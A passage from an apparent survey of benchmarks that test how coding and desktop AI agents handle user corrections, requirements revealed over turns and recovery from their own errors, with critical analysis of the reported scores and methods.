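GPT-5.4 completed 27.6% of DeskCraft's interactive tasks and 31.6% of its 386 ordinary tasks. The interactive tasks came from the harder workflows, so the gap doesn't show how much the simulated user's messages affected performance. The simulated user gives the next instruction even if the agent hasn't finished the current stage, whereas a real user would probably point out the unfinished work first.

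### Undoing the agent's own mistakes

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the errors that InterruptBench leaves out, but its tests don't involve a user. The researchers replayed successful desktop runs three times each to confirm that they were repeatable, then chose a point partway through each run. The same model then deliberately took a wrong action, and the researchers tested whether the agent could restore the earlier state. Recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier state and the rest of the original actions still completed the task. The second condition catches hidden damage, such as a changed settings file.

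When the agents simply continued with the task, they seldom returned to the earlier state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was scored as restoring it in 27.0% of cases when allowed up to 2 actions, but in only 6.4% when allowed up to 10. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. Bang and colleagues take this as evidence that more steps don't help. The scoring may partly explain the drop, because an agent that fixes the mistake and then continues is no longer in the earlier state when it is checked.

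Recovery was about 18 percentage points higher, on average across the models and two test environments, when the researchers explicitly told agents to return to the earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it. A user's correction could have a similar effect, although few users would supply a screenshot of the exact state they want back.

The benefit for whole tasks was smaller. Bang and colleagues added a recovery procedure that starts when a language model detects an error. With it, Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.8% of tasks, compared with 70.3% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically for computer use, dropped from 54.9% to 51.6% because failed attempts to go back could leave it in a worse state.

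*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into three classes. An agent can fully reverse some, such as clearing a draft. It can compensate for others, for example by sending a second message to cancel the first. Others are irreversible, such as a completed payment. A benchmark that included all three would need to check whether the agent chose the right remedy and told the user when none existed.

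Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM, a system that records an agent's changes and can roll some of them back. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two ordinary agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in all 8 of their trials, but they had no rollback function. The results are therefore better evidence about the tool than about the model's ability to take correction.

### People who step in

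Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded agent runs, once through a chat window and once through TaskVM. TaskVM's panel lists what should change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. Something went wrong during each task, such as a conflicting edit by a simulated colleague, and the participant had to change some details while keeping others unchanged.

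Participants rated their ability to control and correct the agent 5.56 out of 7 with the panel and 4.63 with chat. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with the panel, while two people used it a total of 4 times with chat. Most of the panel rollbacks came in tasks whose instructions didn't include one, which suggests that people want to undo an agent's work when they can see how. The median intervention took 85 seconds with the panel and 66 with chat, but this difference may be due to chance.

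Interventions achieved the intended result by the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored attempts with the panel and 18 of 35 with chat. Yang and colleagues treat this as a check that neither interface had easier tasks. But 18 participants succeeded only with the panel, 18 only with chat, one with neither and none with both. If each participant's two results were independent, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Something that alternated between the sessions, such as their order or the assigned tasks, probably determined which attempts succeeded, so the equal totals are poor evidence about the interfaces.

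The replayed runs also can't show how an agent responds to a correction, because the researchers recorded its behaviour beforehand. Fourteen participants later used TaskVM with a live agent on their own tasks. Four of them reported that the agent repeated actions, got stuck or lost track of the task.

*Plover* (2026) presents a system that lets users edit an agent's plan. In its early interviews, participants struggled to correct an agent without losing the work it had already done. Yang and colleagues note that when Plover's first author intervened in 26 failed runs, 23 improved. This is a best case because few users know an agent as well as the person who built it.

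People can also correct a web agent by taking over the browser. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes CowPilot, an agent that takes the user's actions into account when it resumes, but cautions that more chances to intervene don't always make collaboration easier. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* presents a version of CowPilot that asks for input only when a model predicts that the user would want to step in. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average, even though the underlying agent was the same. The result is preliminary, and users had tried the older version first, so familiarity may have raised the ratings.

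A user may keep working on their own computer after the agent starts. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent shares the mouse, keyboard and windows with the user, and can't assume that it caused every change on the screen. A user might fix the wrong starting point on the map without sending a message, and the agent would then have to notice the edit and recognize it as a correction.

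## Coding tasks in which the user reveals requirements turn by turn

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten programming problems to one-sentence summaries. A simulated user who knew the full problem and its solution then commented on up to five attempts. The rankings of the ten tested models often changed, and with the more detailed kinds of feedback, average scores were close to or above those on the full problems.

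Revealing requirements turn by turn has become the most common way to make a coding benchmark interactive. The designer takes a task with a complete specification, gives the agent only a vague opening request, and gives the full specification to a language model that plays the user. The agent learns the missing details by asking for them or by showing work that the user criticises. The designer still grades the final code with the original tests, so no new grader is needed and the result can be compared with the agent's score when it is given the full specification.

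### The simulated user in SWE-Interact

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, took 25 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas, where the agent restructures existing code. They chose the 75 tasks by hand, looking for long instructions with several layers of requirements. A session has four stages:

1. The user sends a short request. The agent explores the repository and proposes a plan, which the user usually accepts without adding much.
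2. The agent writes a first version, commits it and reports back.
3. The user inspects the code and asks for one change. The agent revises the code and reports back again, and this repeats until the user approves or the agent submits.
4. The original task's verifier grades the final code.

The user can search and read the agent's files with commands such as git and grep, but it can't run tests. It knows the requirements but not how the verifier checks them. Its persona is based on the expert nitpicker, the most common type of user in SWE-chat, and it is instructed to let the agent make any decision that the specification doesn't settle.

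In one task, the agent must make a network library carry several independent data streams over one connection. After seeing the first version, the user objects to the configuration settings. In later messages, the user says that the traffic counters have the wrong names, that the function for opening a stream should accept a priority, and that a method is missing. Each message gives the exact form the user wants.

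These messages are worded as corrections, but nobody had told the agent the correct names before it got them wrong. They therefore test whether an agent can replace a reasonable guess, not whether it can repair a violated constraint, the most common breakdown in Tang and colleagues' data. The timing is more realistic, because the user writes only after the agent has stopped and sent a message, which is when most objections in SWE-chat come.

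### Lower scores at a higher cost

All five models solved fewer tasks when the user revealed the requirements gradually. The table compares one run with the full specification against the combined result of two interactive runs, one with Claude Opus 4.7 as the user and one with GPT-5.5.

| Model | Full specification | Revealed in turns (95% interval) | Steps per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
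| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% (20.2–34.3) | 56 → 181 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% (18.5–32.1) | 109 → 425 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% (12.1–24.2) | 72 → 217 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% (9.9–21.2) | 86 → 144 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% (13.2–25.7) | 54 → 175 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

Raghavendra and colleagues give confidence intervals only for the interactive scores. Applying the same formula to the full-specification scores gives intervals of roughly 40% to 62% for Opus 4.8 and 37% to 59% for GPT-5.5, so chance is unlikely to explain either model's drop. Chance could easily explain Sonnet 4.6's drop, which is under three points. The published intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat two runs of the same 75 tasks as 150 separate tasks.

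The extra cost looks larger per solved task. Opus 4.8 cost about $10 per solved task with the full specification and about $44 with the simulated user. For GPT-5.5, the cost rose from about $6 to $40.

Most sessions had around seven user messages. Kimi K2.6 had far fewer, because it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could mention the remaining requirements. This partly explains its low score.

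The models were current when Raghavendra and colleagues released the benchmark in June 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them.

### Goals addressed and tests failed

To test whether agents had learned what the user wanted, the researchers had GPT-5.5 turn each specification into a checklist of 6 to 18 weighted items totaling 100 points. Sonnet 4.6 then scored the agent's plan and every committed version against the checklist.

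The best models' plans already covered more than 80% of the goals on average. In a task about importing author records into a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. The user had asked in the opening message for new identifiers to be merged into existing records and for an error on conflicts, but Gemini's plan left out much of both. The score therefore partly measures how carefully a model reads the first message.

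Nearly all models scored lower on their first version of the code than on their plan, partly because the grading model was more lenient with plans. Scores then rose as the user gave feedback, and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 ended above 90%. These three models solved only about a fifth to a quarter of the tasks. A model can score high on the checklist and still fail a task, because a patch that addresses nine goals out of ten fails a verifier that requires all ten, and code that addresses a goal can contain a bug. The researchers report no checklist scores for the runs with the full specification, so it is unclear whether agents in the interactive runs addressed fewer goals or implemented them less accurately.

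GPT-5.5 also labelled the causes of failure in 287 failed interactive runs, with more than one label allowed per run:

- Technical bugs made up about a third of the labels. In the data-stream task, one agent added the counters the user wanted, but the count of bytes sent stayed at zero.
- Forgotten requirements made up another third. One agent added a way to promote a message consumer by hand but left out the cancellation notice that the user had asked for earlier.
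- Misreadings and bad assumptions made up about 14%.
- Requirements that the user never revealed made up about 12%.
- Regressions, in which a later change broke something that had worked, made up the small remainder.

Most of the undisclosed requirements are faults in the test. In one case, the user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed hosts. The verifier also called the function without the list, although the user had never said the list was optional. Some requirements may have been labeled undisclosed because the agent submitted early, as Kimi K2.6 did, and missed them.

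These faults can't explain the whole drop. Opus 4.8 failed 110 of its 150 interactive runs. Even if 12% of those failures were due only to an undisclosed requirement, fixing the fault would raise its score to about 35%, still well below 50.7%.

The simulated user is instructed to look for missing features before it approves the work, so when the agent forgot a requirement, the user missed the omission too, unless the agent submitted early. The labels don't show why scores fell, because the researchers didn't label the failures in the full-specification runs. Technical bugs, for example, may be just as common in those runs.

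### Agents that have to ask

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) converts all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into conversations with a simulated user. The opening request paraphrases the title of the issue and leaves out details needed for the fix. The simulated user, played by Llama 3.3 70B, has the full text of the issue but no access to the code, the tests or the solution. It only replies to the agent's messages, mainly with clarifications, so the agent has to ask for most of what it needs.

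The researchers tested each model in three agents. OpenHands is an ordinary coding agent, and OH Interactive is a version designed to ask questions when something is ambiguous. The third, their own schema-guided agent, first lists what it needs to know, such as the expected behaviour and the steps that reproduce a bug. It marks missing entries as unknown and asks about them before writing the fix.

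| Model | OpenHands | OH Interactive | Schema-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

For each model, the agent that asked for the most information also solved the most tasks. GPT-5-mini gained more than 24 points without any change to the model, so a low score on such a test can result from the agent's instructions rather than a poor ability to use answers.

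More questions don't always help. In one session, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions about a simple fix, and the user answered two. GPT-5 didn't follow up on an unanswered question about invalid inputs, and its code ignored those inputs when it should have raised an error. King and Flanigan conclude that models that are good at coding aren't always good at dialogue. The scores are weak evidence for this, since GPT-5-mini leads GPT-5 by only four tasks out of 500 with the best agent.

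King and Flanigan also ran the schema-guided agent on 50 tasks where, after the opening request, every message it sent got the reply that the user wasn't available. Without the user's answers, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 68% to 40%, GPT-5's from 58% to 44%, Qwen3 Coder's from 38% to 26% and Devstral's from 42% to 32%. GPT-5 still solved 44% of the tasks from little more than a reworded title. It may have worked out the rest from the repository, or it may have remembered the fix from training. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because of such contamination.

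This comparison shows how much agents benefit from having a user to ask. The researchers didn't run the same agents with the full issue text, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much worse agents do when they learn requirements late.

### Four kinds of user in SWE-Journey

*SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks and varies the user. Claude Opus 4.8 planned each task as a chain of subtasks in an existing repository, and GLM-5.2 wrote the requests, reference patches and tests. The benchmark has 30 tasks with 594 subtasks in total. Together, the reference patches for a task change an average of 768 lines in about ten files.

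GLM-5.2 also plays the user, in one of four personas. It can inspect the repository and run the hidden tests for a subtask. It keeps a confidence score that starts at 50 and changes by at most 10 points per turn, and it gives up if the score reaches zero.

The main measure is the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass at the end of the session. It gives partial credit, so its percentages aren't comparable with resolve rates. For 11 of the 13 models, the researchers also ran the same tasks with every requirement in a single opening prompt and no user.

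| Source of the requirements | Behaviour | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | Describes symptoms, may start with a wrong idea, doesn't check the code | 21.8% |
| Product manager | Sets a stable goal, doesn't check the code | 28.4% |
| New developer | Directs each step, may change direction, checks results once | 34.1% |
| Single opening prompt | No user | 60.3% |
| Software architect | Agrees the scope first, adds details, tests systematically | 75.9% |

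All 11 models scored higher with the single prompt than with the first three personas, but lower than with the architect. Claude Opus 5, which wasn't in that comparison, passed 28.4% of the tests with the non-coder and 93.6% with the architect, so the underlying tasks were within its ability.

These results combine the effects of several differences. The personas vary in knowledge, in how much they reveal and in how they check the work, and Deng, Wang and colleagues note that their design can't separate these effects. The architect's checking probably matters a great deal, because the simulated user can run hidden tests and report what fails, while an agent with the single prompt gets no test feedback. Interactive sessions can also use far more computation, since they allow up to 250 steps per user turn, while the single prompt allows 2,000 steps in total.

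The low score with the non-coder persona calls for similar caution. The persona is based on only 27 SWE-chat sessions, in which stable goals were more common than average. The researchers gave it a changing goal anyway, partly to test agents with a less cooperative user.

The researchers ran each stage's tests when the simulated user believed the stage was finished. Across all 13 models, 20.2% of these tests passed with the non-coder, compared with 78.1% with the architect. A user who can't check the work often accepts code that doesn't do what they wanted, and then has no reason to send a correction.

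Another language model judged whether the agent was changing the right part of the code. In turns where the agent had settled on a place to edit, that place was wrong 72.2% of the time with the non-coder and 22.5% with the architect. In one session, GLM-5.2 worked from a description of a symptom until the new developer pointed it to the functions that convert time zones.

### Where the findings agree

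In all three benchmarks, most models' scores on the same tasks changed by 10 points or more depending on what the user supplied. A score from one simulated user is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do with another.

Agents also failed after they had the information they needed. In SWE-Interact, technical bugs and forgotten requirements were far more common than undisclosed requirements. In SWE-Journey, the DeepSeek and Qwen models noticed a problem and dismissed it without good reason in about 16% of turns.

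The evidence on asking the user questions is less consistent. In Dialogue-SWEBench, asking more questions was associated with higher scores. In SWE-Journey, Claude Opus 5 asked questions in 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, yet their overall scores were almost the same.

Interaction doesn't seem to change how models rank much. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lead SWE-Interact with and without the user, and the two rankings in SWE-Journey have a correlation of 0.87. The change in score still varies by model, so the full-specification score doesn't precisely predict the interactive one.

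### Possible causes of the drop

The fall in performance in SWE-Interact has at least four possible causes. The user may withhold or garble details needed to pass the tests. The agent may be poor at acting on feedback, or it may lose track of requirements as the conversation grows. It may also choose a wrong design early and have trouble reworking it.

A simple test could show whether the user's messages leave out necessary information, but none of these benchmarks includes it. A researcher would give a fresh agent the original code and all the user's messages from a finished session as one request. If the agent solved about half of the tasks, the messages contained enough information and gradual delivery caused the drop; if it solved only a quarter, they left out too much. In SWE-Interact's closest comparison, a neutral user gave requirements more freely, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved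 29.3% of the tasks. Gradual delivery therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The neutral user still rewords the specification and can approve unfinished work, and either could explain some of the rest.

Revealing requirements gradually can even raise agents' scores. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks, each split into two to eight stages. Across 12 models, agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. When they also received up to two failure reports per stage, they completed 64.1%.

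Two differences in design may explain why FeatureLoop and SWE-Interact support opposite conclusions. In FeatureLoop, tests determine which requirements the code doesn't yet meet, and the next request covers them, so the simulated user can't leave one out. The stages also build on one another, so correct early work stays correct. In SWE-Interact, the agent builds a complete first version from a vague request and then learns which of its guesses were wrong.

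Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) also warn in *SWE-DIVE* that splitting a task into smaller requests might make it easier. In their pilot of 11 tasks with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent solved three tasks when given the full issue and three or four with each of three simulated personas. The pilot had too few tasks to show a difference in either direction.

The length of the conversation alone is unlikely to be the cause. FeatureLoop's agents kept the whole conversation and still did better with staged requests. In SWE-Journey, sessions with the new developer and sessions with the architect both averaged about 26 turns, but agents passed more than twice as many tests with the architect. A direct test would clear the agent's history partway through, give it one merged list of requirements and let it continue from the current code. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on web tasks,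 agents with the merged list did better if they kept their history, which is further evidence that length isn't the cause. The coding benchmarks don't include an equivalent test.

Feng and colleagues measured agents' response to feedback more directly. When a request contained information that the agent couldn't have had earlier, the new feature worked after the first response in 77.3% of cases. When a stage failed and the agent received a report of the failure, the agent fully corrected the stage within two revisions in only 15.4% of cases. The failed stages were probably harder to begin with, so the gap probably overstates how much harder it is to repair a feature than to add one. Still, the result is consistent with the SWE-Interact failures in which the agent knew about a requirement but got it wrong.

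A researcher could isolate the effect of an early wrong design by comparing an agent that continues from its own code with one that receives correct code for the same stage. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with scripted rounds of instructions, discusses a scoring variant that moves the agent forward to reference code. SWE-Journey ran part of this comparison when checking that its subtasks were solvable. It applied the correct patches for all earlier subtasks and gave two models up to four attempts each at the next one. At least one attempt passed for 77.7% of the subtasks. But SWE-Journey didn't give the same models the same number of attempts from their own earlier code, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents' earlier mistakes lowered their success rate.

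Raghavendra and colleagues measured how much agents rewrote. They added up the lines changed in every revision, subtracted the lines changed in the final patch, and divided the result by the size of the final patch. An agent that changes 500 lines over a session to produce a 250-line patch has an overhead of 100%. Opus 4.8 had clearly the lowest overhead of the five models but the largest drop in score, so extensive rewriting is unlikely to be the main reason for its drop. A small amount of rework could still lower the score if it left part of the wrong design in place, which the line count wouldn't show.

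## Coding tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions

The simulated users in SWE-Interact and SWE-Journey work from specifications that researchers prepared for a benchmark. SWE-Together, which Wu and colleagues at Meta released in June 2026, takes its tasks and user messages from recorded coding sessions, so its corrections reflect what real developers objected to. But those developers were responding to a different agent, so a benchmark can't simply send their messages to a new agent.

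### Why a recorded conversation can't be replayed

*SWE-WhatIf* describes a session in which a developer wanted a small change to a command-line tool, so that `entire explain` would print its help text whenever someone gave it an argument without a flag saying what to explain. The recorded agent began editing at once, but the developer rejected the edit and told it to create a new branch (a separate line of changes) first. After the patch, a second agent reviewed the code and suggested a short hint explaining why the help text appears. The developer asked for the hint if adding it was a small change.

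Messages replayed in the same order may not fit what a new agent does. If the agent creates a branch without being told, the first correction is for something it didn't do. If its review doesn't suggest a hint, the last message refers to a suggestion that nobody made. In one replay, the new agent also made a mistake that no recorded message addresses. Its version printed the help text even when a flag was present.

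Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that a recorded session doesn't determine the right reply to a new agent. The reply has to keep the original user's goals and constraints but respond to the work the new agent has done. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *TurnFlow* for chat benchmarks, where the user's messages are scripted before the tested model has answered.

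*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by removing the user and merging everything the developer still wanted by the end of the work into one complete task statement. In the paper's data, 87.6% of tasks depend on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised after the opening message, and about 14% span more than one session. The best of 12 combinations of model and harness solved 39.3% of the 242 public tasks. Because the agent gets the final requirements at the start, the test doesn't measure how it responds to correction.

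*VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, keeps the developer's real corrections but still uses no simulated user. It splits recorded sessions in which an agent failed into separate single-turn tasks that include what the developer wrote. The corrections therefore address the recorded agent's mistakes, not those of the agent under test.

### From 11,260 sessions to 109 tasks

SWE-Together keeps the conversation and adapts it to each agent. Wu and colleagues started with four public collections of sessions, including an early release of SWE-chat.

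| Source | Recorded sessions | Tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 5,851 | 48 | 0.82% |
| Pi-staging | 2,397 | 23 | 0.96% |
| DataClaw | 2,228 | 29 | 1.30% |
| Hyperswitch | 784 | 9 | 1.15% |
| Total | 11,260 | 109 | 0.97% |

The selection has three stages:

1. Fixed rules keep sessions with several genuine user messages, edits by the agent and an identifiable public repository. They remove sessions in which the person wrote most of the final change. *SWE-WhatIf*, which reuses these filters, gives two of the thresholds: the repository needs at least 10 stars on GitHub, and the agent must have written at least 30% of the code.
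2. A language model reads a summary of each remaining session and judges whether a new agent could redo the work on an isolated machine. It rejects sessions whose main result depends on something outside the repository, such as a deployment, private credentials or a live service. A session that merely ends by uploading the finished code can stay.
3. An agent restores the repository to a fixed earlier version inside a sandbox, finds the commands that install and test the project, and checks again that the task is workable. It then writes tests and the instructions for the simulated user.

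The agent under test starts with the restored repository and the developer's original first message.

### A user who stays silent by default

The simulated user's instructions describe what the developer wanted, the constraints on the work, and the conditions that led to each later message. For the help-text session, one condition might be that the agent has started editing without creating a branch. The instructions are the same for every agent.

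Each time the agent stops, the simulated user receives a summary of what it did, what it wrote and which files it changed. The simulated user also has a record of its own earlier decisions. It then takes one of five actions:

- "No-op" means that it stays silent and lets the agent continue.
- "Question" asks the agent to clarify something.
- "Redirect" steers the agent away from an unproductive approach.
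- "New requirement" adds a further request.
- "Check external" asks the agent to inspect something outside its current work.

By default, the simulated user holds back the recorded message, gives the agent a neutral prompt to continue, and keeps the message for later. An agent that creates the branch unprompted should therefore never receive the complaint about the branch, and if an agent reaches a problem later than in the recorded session, the simulated user should wait until then to raise it. The simulated user keeps the messages in their original order. In a test with 52 of the tasks, people couldn't reliably tell the simulated users from the real ones.

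This design's weakness is that the instructions cover only situations that arose in the recording. *SWE-WhatIf* tested the simulator on 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together. In 96.1% of the replays, the simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in, or kept the session going after the real user had stopped. This happened mostly when the new agent departed from the recorded session and no prepared message fitted.

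That figure probably overstates the problem. A whole replay counts as passive if it contains one passive moment, and the labels came from a language model whose agreement with a human labeller was only moderate to good. *SWE-WhatIf* also ran the simulator on a model of its own choosing and made it reply every time the agent stopped, even though the simulator was designed mainly to stay silent. Even so, an agent that makes an unusual mistake may well go uncorrected in SWE-Together.

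### Grading the code and counting the corrections

Recorded sessions rarely come with suitable tests. In the public tasks Lu and colleagues built, 57.9% of the reference patches change no test files. Tests written afterwards can reject a valid solution that differs from the recorded one, or require behaviour the user never requested.

Wu and colleagues therefore combine tests with a rubric judge, a language model that grades the final repository against a list of weighted goals. They fix the list once per task, before grading any agent's work. The judge can inspect the repository and use test results as evidence, and it marks each goal as met or not met:

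score = Σ *w*ᵍ 1[goal *g* is met]

The weights *w*ᵍ add up to 1, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. Suppose a task has four goals with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that misses only the last goal scores 0.90 and passes, while one that misses only the third scores 0.80 and fails.

Each model attempts every task twice. The main result, pass@1, is the share of runs that pass. A stricter measure, pass², counts a task only if both runs pass. The stable solve rate averages the two scores and then applies the passing threshold. If the runs score 1.00 and 0.75, only the first passes, so the task adds half a success to pass@1 and nothing to pass². It still counts as solved under the stable solve rate because the average, 0.875, meets the threshold.

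To measure steering, another language model labels every message from the simulated user. A correction says outright that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track. A nudge only implies it, for instance by asking whether the agent is sure that the flags still work. New requests, neutral checks, approvals and background information don't count. The formula is:

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

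If the user corrects the agent twice, nudges it once and adds one new request, the run has a User Correction of 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. Lower is better. The designers chose the weight of 0.2 by judgement, and it makes five nudges equal to one correction. Message length doesn't affect the score, so a one-line reminder adds as much as a long explanation of a design error.

### Results for seven models

All seven models ran in the same harness, opencode. The fifth column below, which is not in the paper, is User Correction divided by pass@1, which gives the weighted number of corrections per successful run.

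| Model | pass@1 | pass² | User Correction | User Correction ÷ pass@1 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 | 2.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 | 2.7 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 | 3.0 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 | 3.7 | 21.0 |
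| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 | 5.4 | 36.2 |

Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate and the fewest corrections, and MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest success rate and the most corrections. With 109 tasks, chance could explain the five-point gap between Opus 4.8 and the next two models, but it is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between Opus 4.8 and MiniMax-2.7.

Many successes were not repeated on a second run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 48% of its runs but passed both runs on only 29% of tasks. Some of this variation may come from the simulated user, which can respond differently even if the agent does much the same thing.

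The number of corrections is also a poor predictor of how long a user waits. GPT-5.5 received slightly more corrections than Opus 4.8 but took less than half the time and produced about 30,000 tokens per task, compared with 74,000 for Opus 4.8. Part of the time saved may come from differences in the servers that run the models.

The scores need a reference point, because even the code from the original sessions doesn't always pass. Wu and colleagues could extract a reference patch for 93 of the 109 tasks, and 73 of those patches, or 78%, reached the 0.85 threshold. They found three reasons for the shortfall:

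- About 35% of the unmet goals concern how the agent works, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining the change to the user. A patch can't show any of that.
- Some patches contain only part of the work, because the original developer spread it over several commits or sessions.
- Some recorded solutions were flawed. One session fixed several paths through the code but left the main bug in place.

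Wu and colleagues argue that these faults affect all submissions similarly because the same rubric applies to every agent. That makes comparisons between models reasonable, but the 37% of runs that Opus 4.8 failed probably include some with correct code. The 78% is not an upper limit, and it covers fewer tasks than the models' scores do. Lu and colleagues limit one form of this problem by discarding any task whose reference patch fails their rubric for code quality.

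Newer models don't clearly score higher than earlier ones. According to *SWE-WhatIf*, the SWE-Together leaderboard in October 2026 listed pass@1 scores of 61.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 53.2% for Kimi K3, 51.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50.5% for GPT-6 Sol. Goals that no patch can meet may be lowering the scores. The tasks or the grading may also have changed since June, which would mean the June and October scores aren't comparable.

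### Whether stronger agents need less steering

Across the seven models, User Correction and pass@1 have a correlation of −0.92, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less human pushback to reach the same outcome.

Part of this correlation is built into the benchmark, because the simulated user objects when the work is wrong or incomplete, and the rubric deducts points for much the same faults. If two agents respond to corrections equally well but one makes half as many mistakes, that one will receive fewer corrections and probably score higher. The correlation is therefore good evidence that stronger models make fewer mistakes that a user would object to, but not that they make better use of corrections.

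MiniMax-2.7 also failed more often despite receiving more corrections, so the comparison mixes the amount of steering with the quality of the result. A more direct test of the claim would compare runs that ended with the same score, or give each model the same task with and without the corrections.

The correlation is based on only seven models, including two versions of Claude Opus and two of GLM. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.99 to −0.54, and even that treats the models as independent. The result depends heavily on the models at either end, Opus 4.8 and MiniMax-2.7. Without them, the correlation weakens to about −0.63. Among the four models with success rates between 52% and 58%, the two better ones received slightly more corrections. Wu and colleagues found that the relationship also holds on harder tasks and on tasks with at least one correction, but these are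 subsets of the same seven models' runs.

Dividing corrections per run by the success rate gives the number of corrections per success, including those made in failed runs. MiniMax-2.7 received 1.6 times as many corrections per run as Opus 4.8, but 2.5 times as many per success. The two GLM models received slightly fewer corrections per run than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, but slightly more per success. Because dividing by the success rate automatically favours models that succeed more often, this ratio can't provide further support for the claim.

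Later results give the claim less support. *SWE-WhatIf* ran five newer models on 58 of SWE-Together's tasks with a different simulated user, which tracks what the developer wanted and writes new messages to suit the agent's work. Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the goals and received an average of 6.4 messages. GPT-6 Luna met the fewest goals (57.9%) and received the fewest messages (6.2). Across the five models, the correlation between goals met and messages received is close to zero. The message counts include new requests as well as corrections, and each model attempted each task only once, so these results don't directly contradict Wu and colleagues. But they suggest that better agents don't necessarily receive fewer messages.

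*SWE-WhatIf* also tested whether simulated users distinguish good behaviour from bad. For each of the 89 sessions, it compared two versions of one agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and one told to avoid them. The comparison used a score that rises with task success and falls with the number of user messages. With SWE-Together's simulator, the version told to avoid those actions won 55.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, a result that could be due to chance. With *SWE-WhatIf*'s own simulator, it won 66.3%, significantly more than half.

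In 25% of the tasks with SWE-Together's simulator, the careful version achieved more but received more messages. Some of those messages were probably neutral prompts to continue, which User Correction would ignore. The test therefore shows only that the simulator's messages are an unreliable sign of how many known mistakes an agent has avoided, not that User Correction is wrong.

### Work that the selection removes

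Fewer than 1% of recorded sessions became tasks. Wu and colleagues wanted tasks with clear goals and results that a grader could check, and they acknowledge that the benchmark therefore includes little ambiguous or open-ended work. A developer who is still deciding what to build may correct an agent often, but such a session has no fixed result to grade.

The filters may also remove some of the most serious failures. When an agent can't follow corrections, a developer may give up on it and write the code themselves. The first stage excludes sessions in which the person wrote most of the final change. SWE-chat, the largest source, already lacks sessions that ended without a commit. The remaining tasks come disproportionately from sessions in which the agent was useful.

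Some of the 109 tasks may contain no correction. *SWE-WhatIf* could use only 65 of them for its own tests, because those tests required that the user had objected to something, the recording made the user's wishes clear, and the agent could redo the work without outside resources.

SWE-Together's simulated user is also more limited than a real one. It can't interrupt the agent, so an agent that misreads the request can work for many minutes before the user objects. Few interruptions are lost this way, since SWE-chat's users seldom made them. The simulated user also can't edit files, which is probably a larger limitation because SWE-chat's users often deleted unwanted code themselves. The simulated user has to request each such change or leave the code as it is.

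The simulated user works only from text and can't see the program running, so it can easily miss a fault that appears only on screen.

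## Testing edits by the user, revised constraints and accumulated requirements

People who work with coding agents often change the code themselves. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat's sessions. The simulated users in most coding benchmarks can only send messages, but SWE-Touch edits the agent's code during a run. Two other benchmarks give the agent a longer series of instructions than InterruptBench, whose main test sends a single message. In RealCLI, a scripted user revises and contradicts earlier instructions, and in EvoCode-Bench, requirements accumulate on the same program for up to 15 rounds.

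### Wrong edits in the middle of a run

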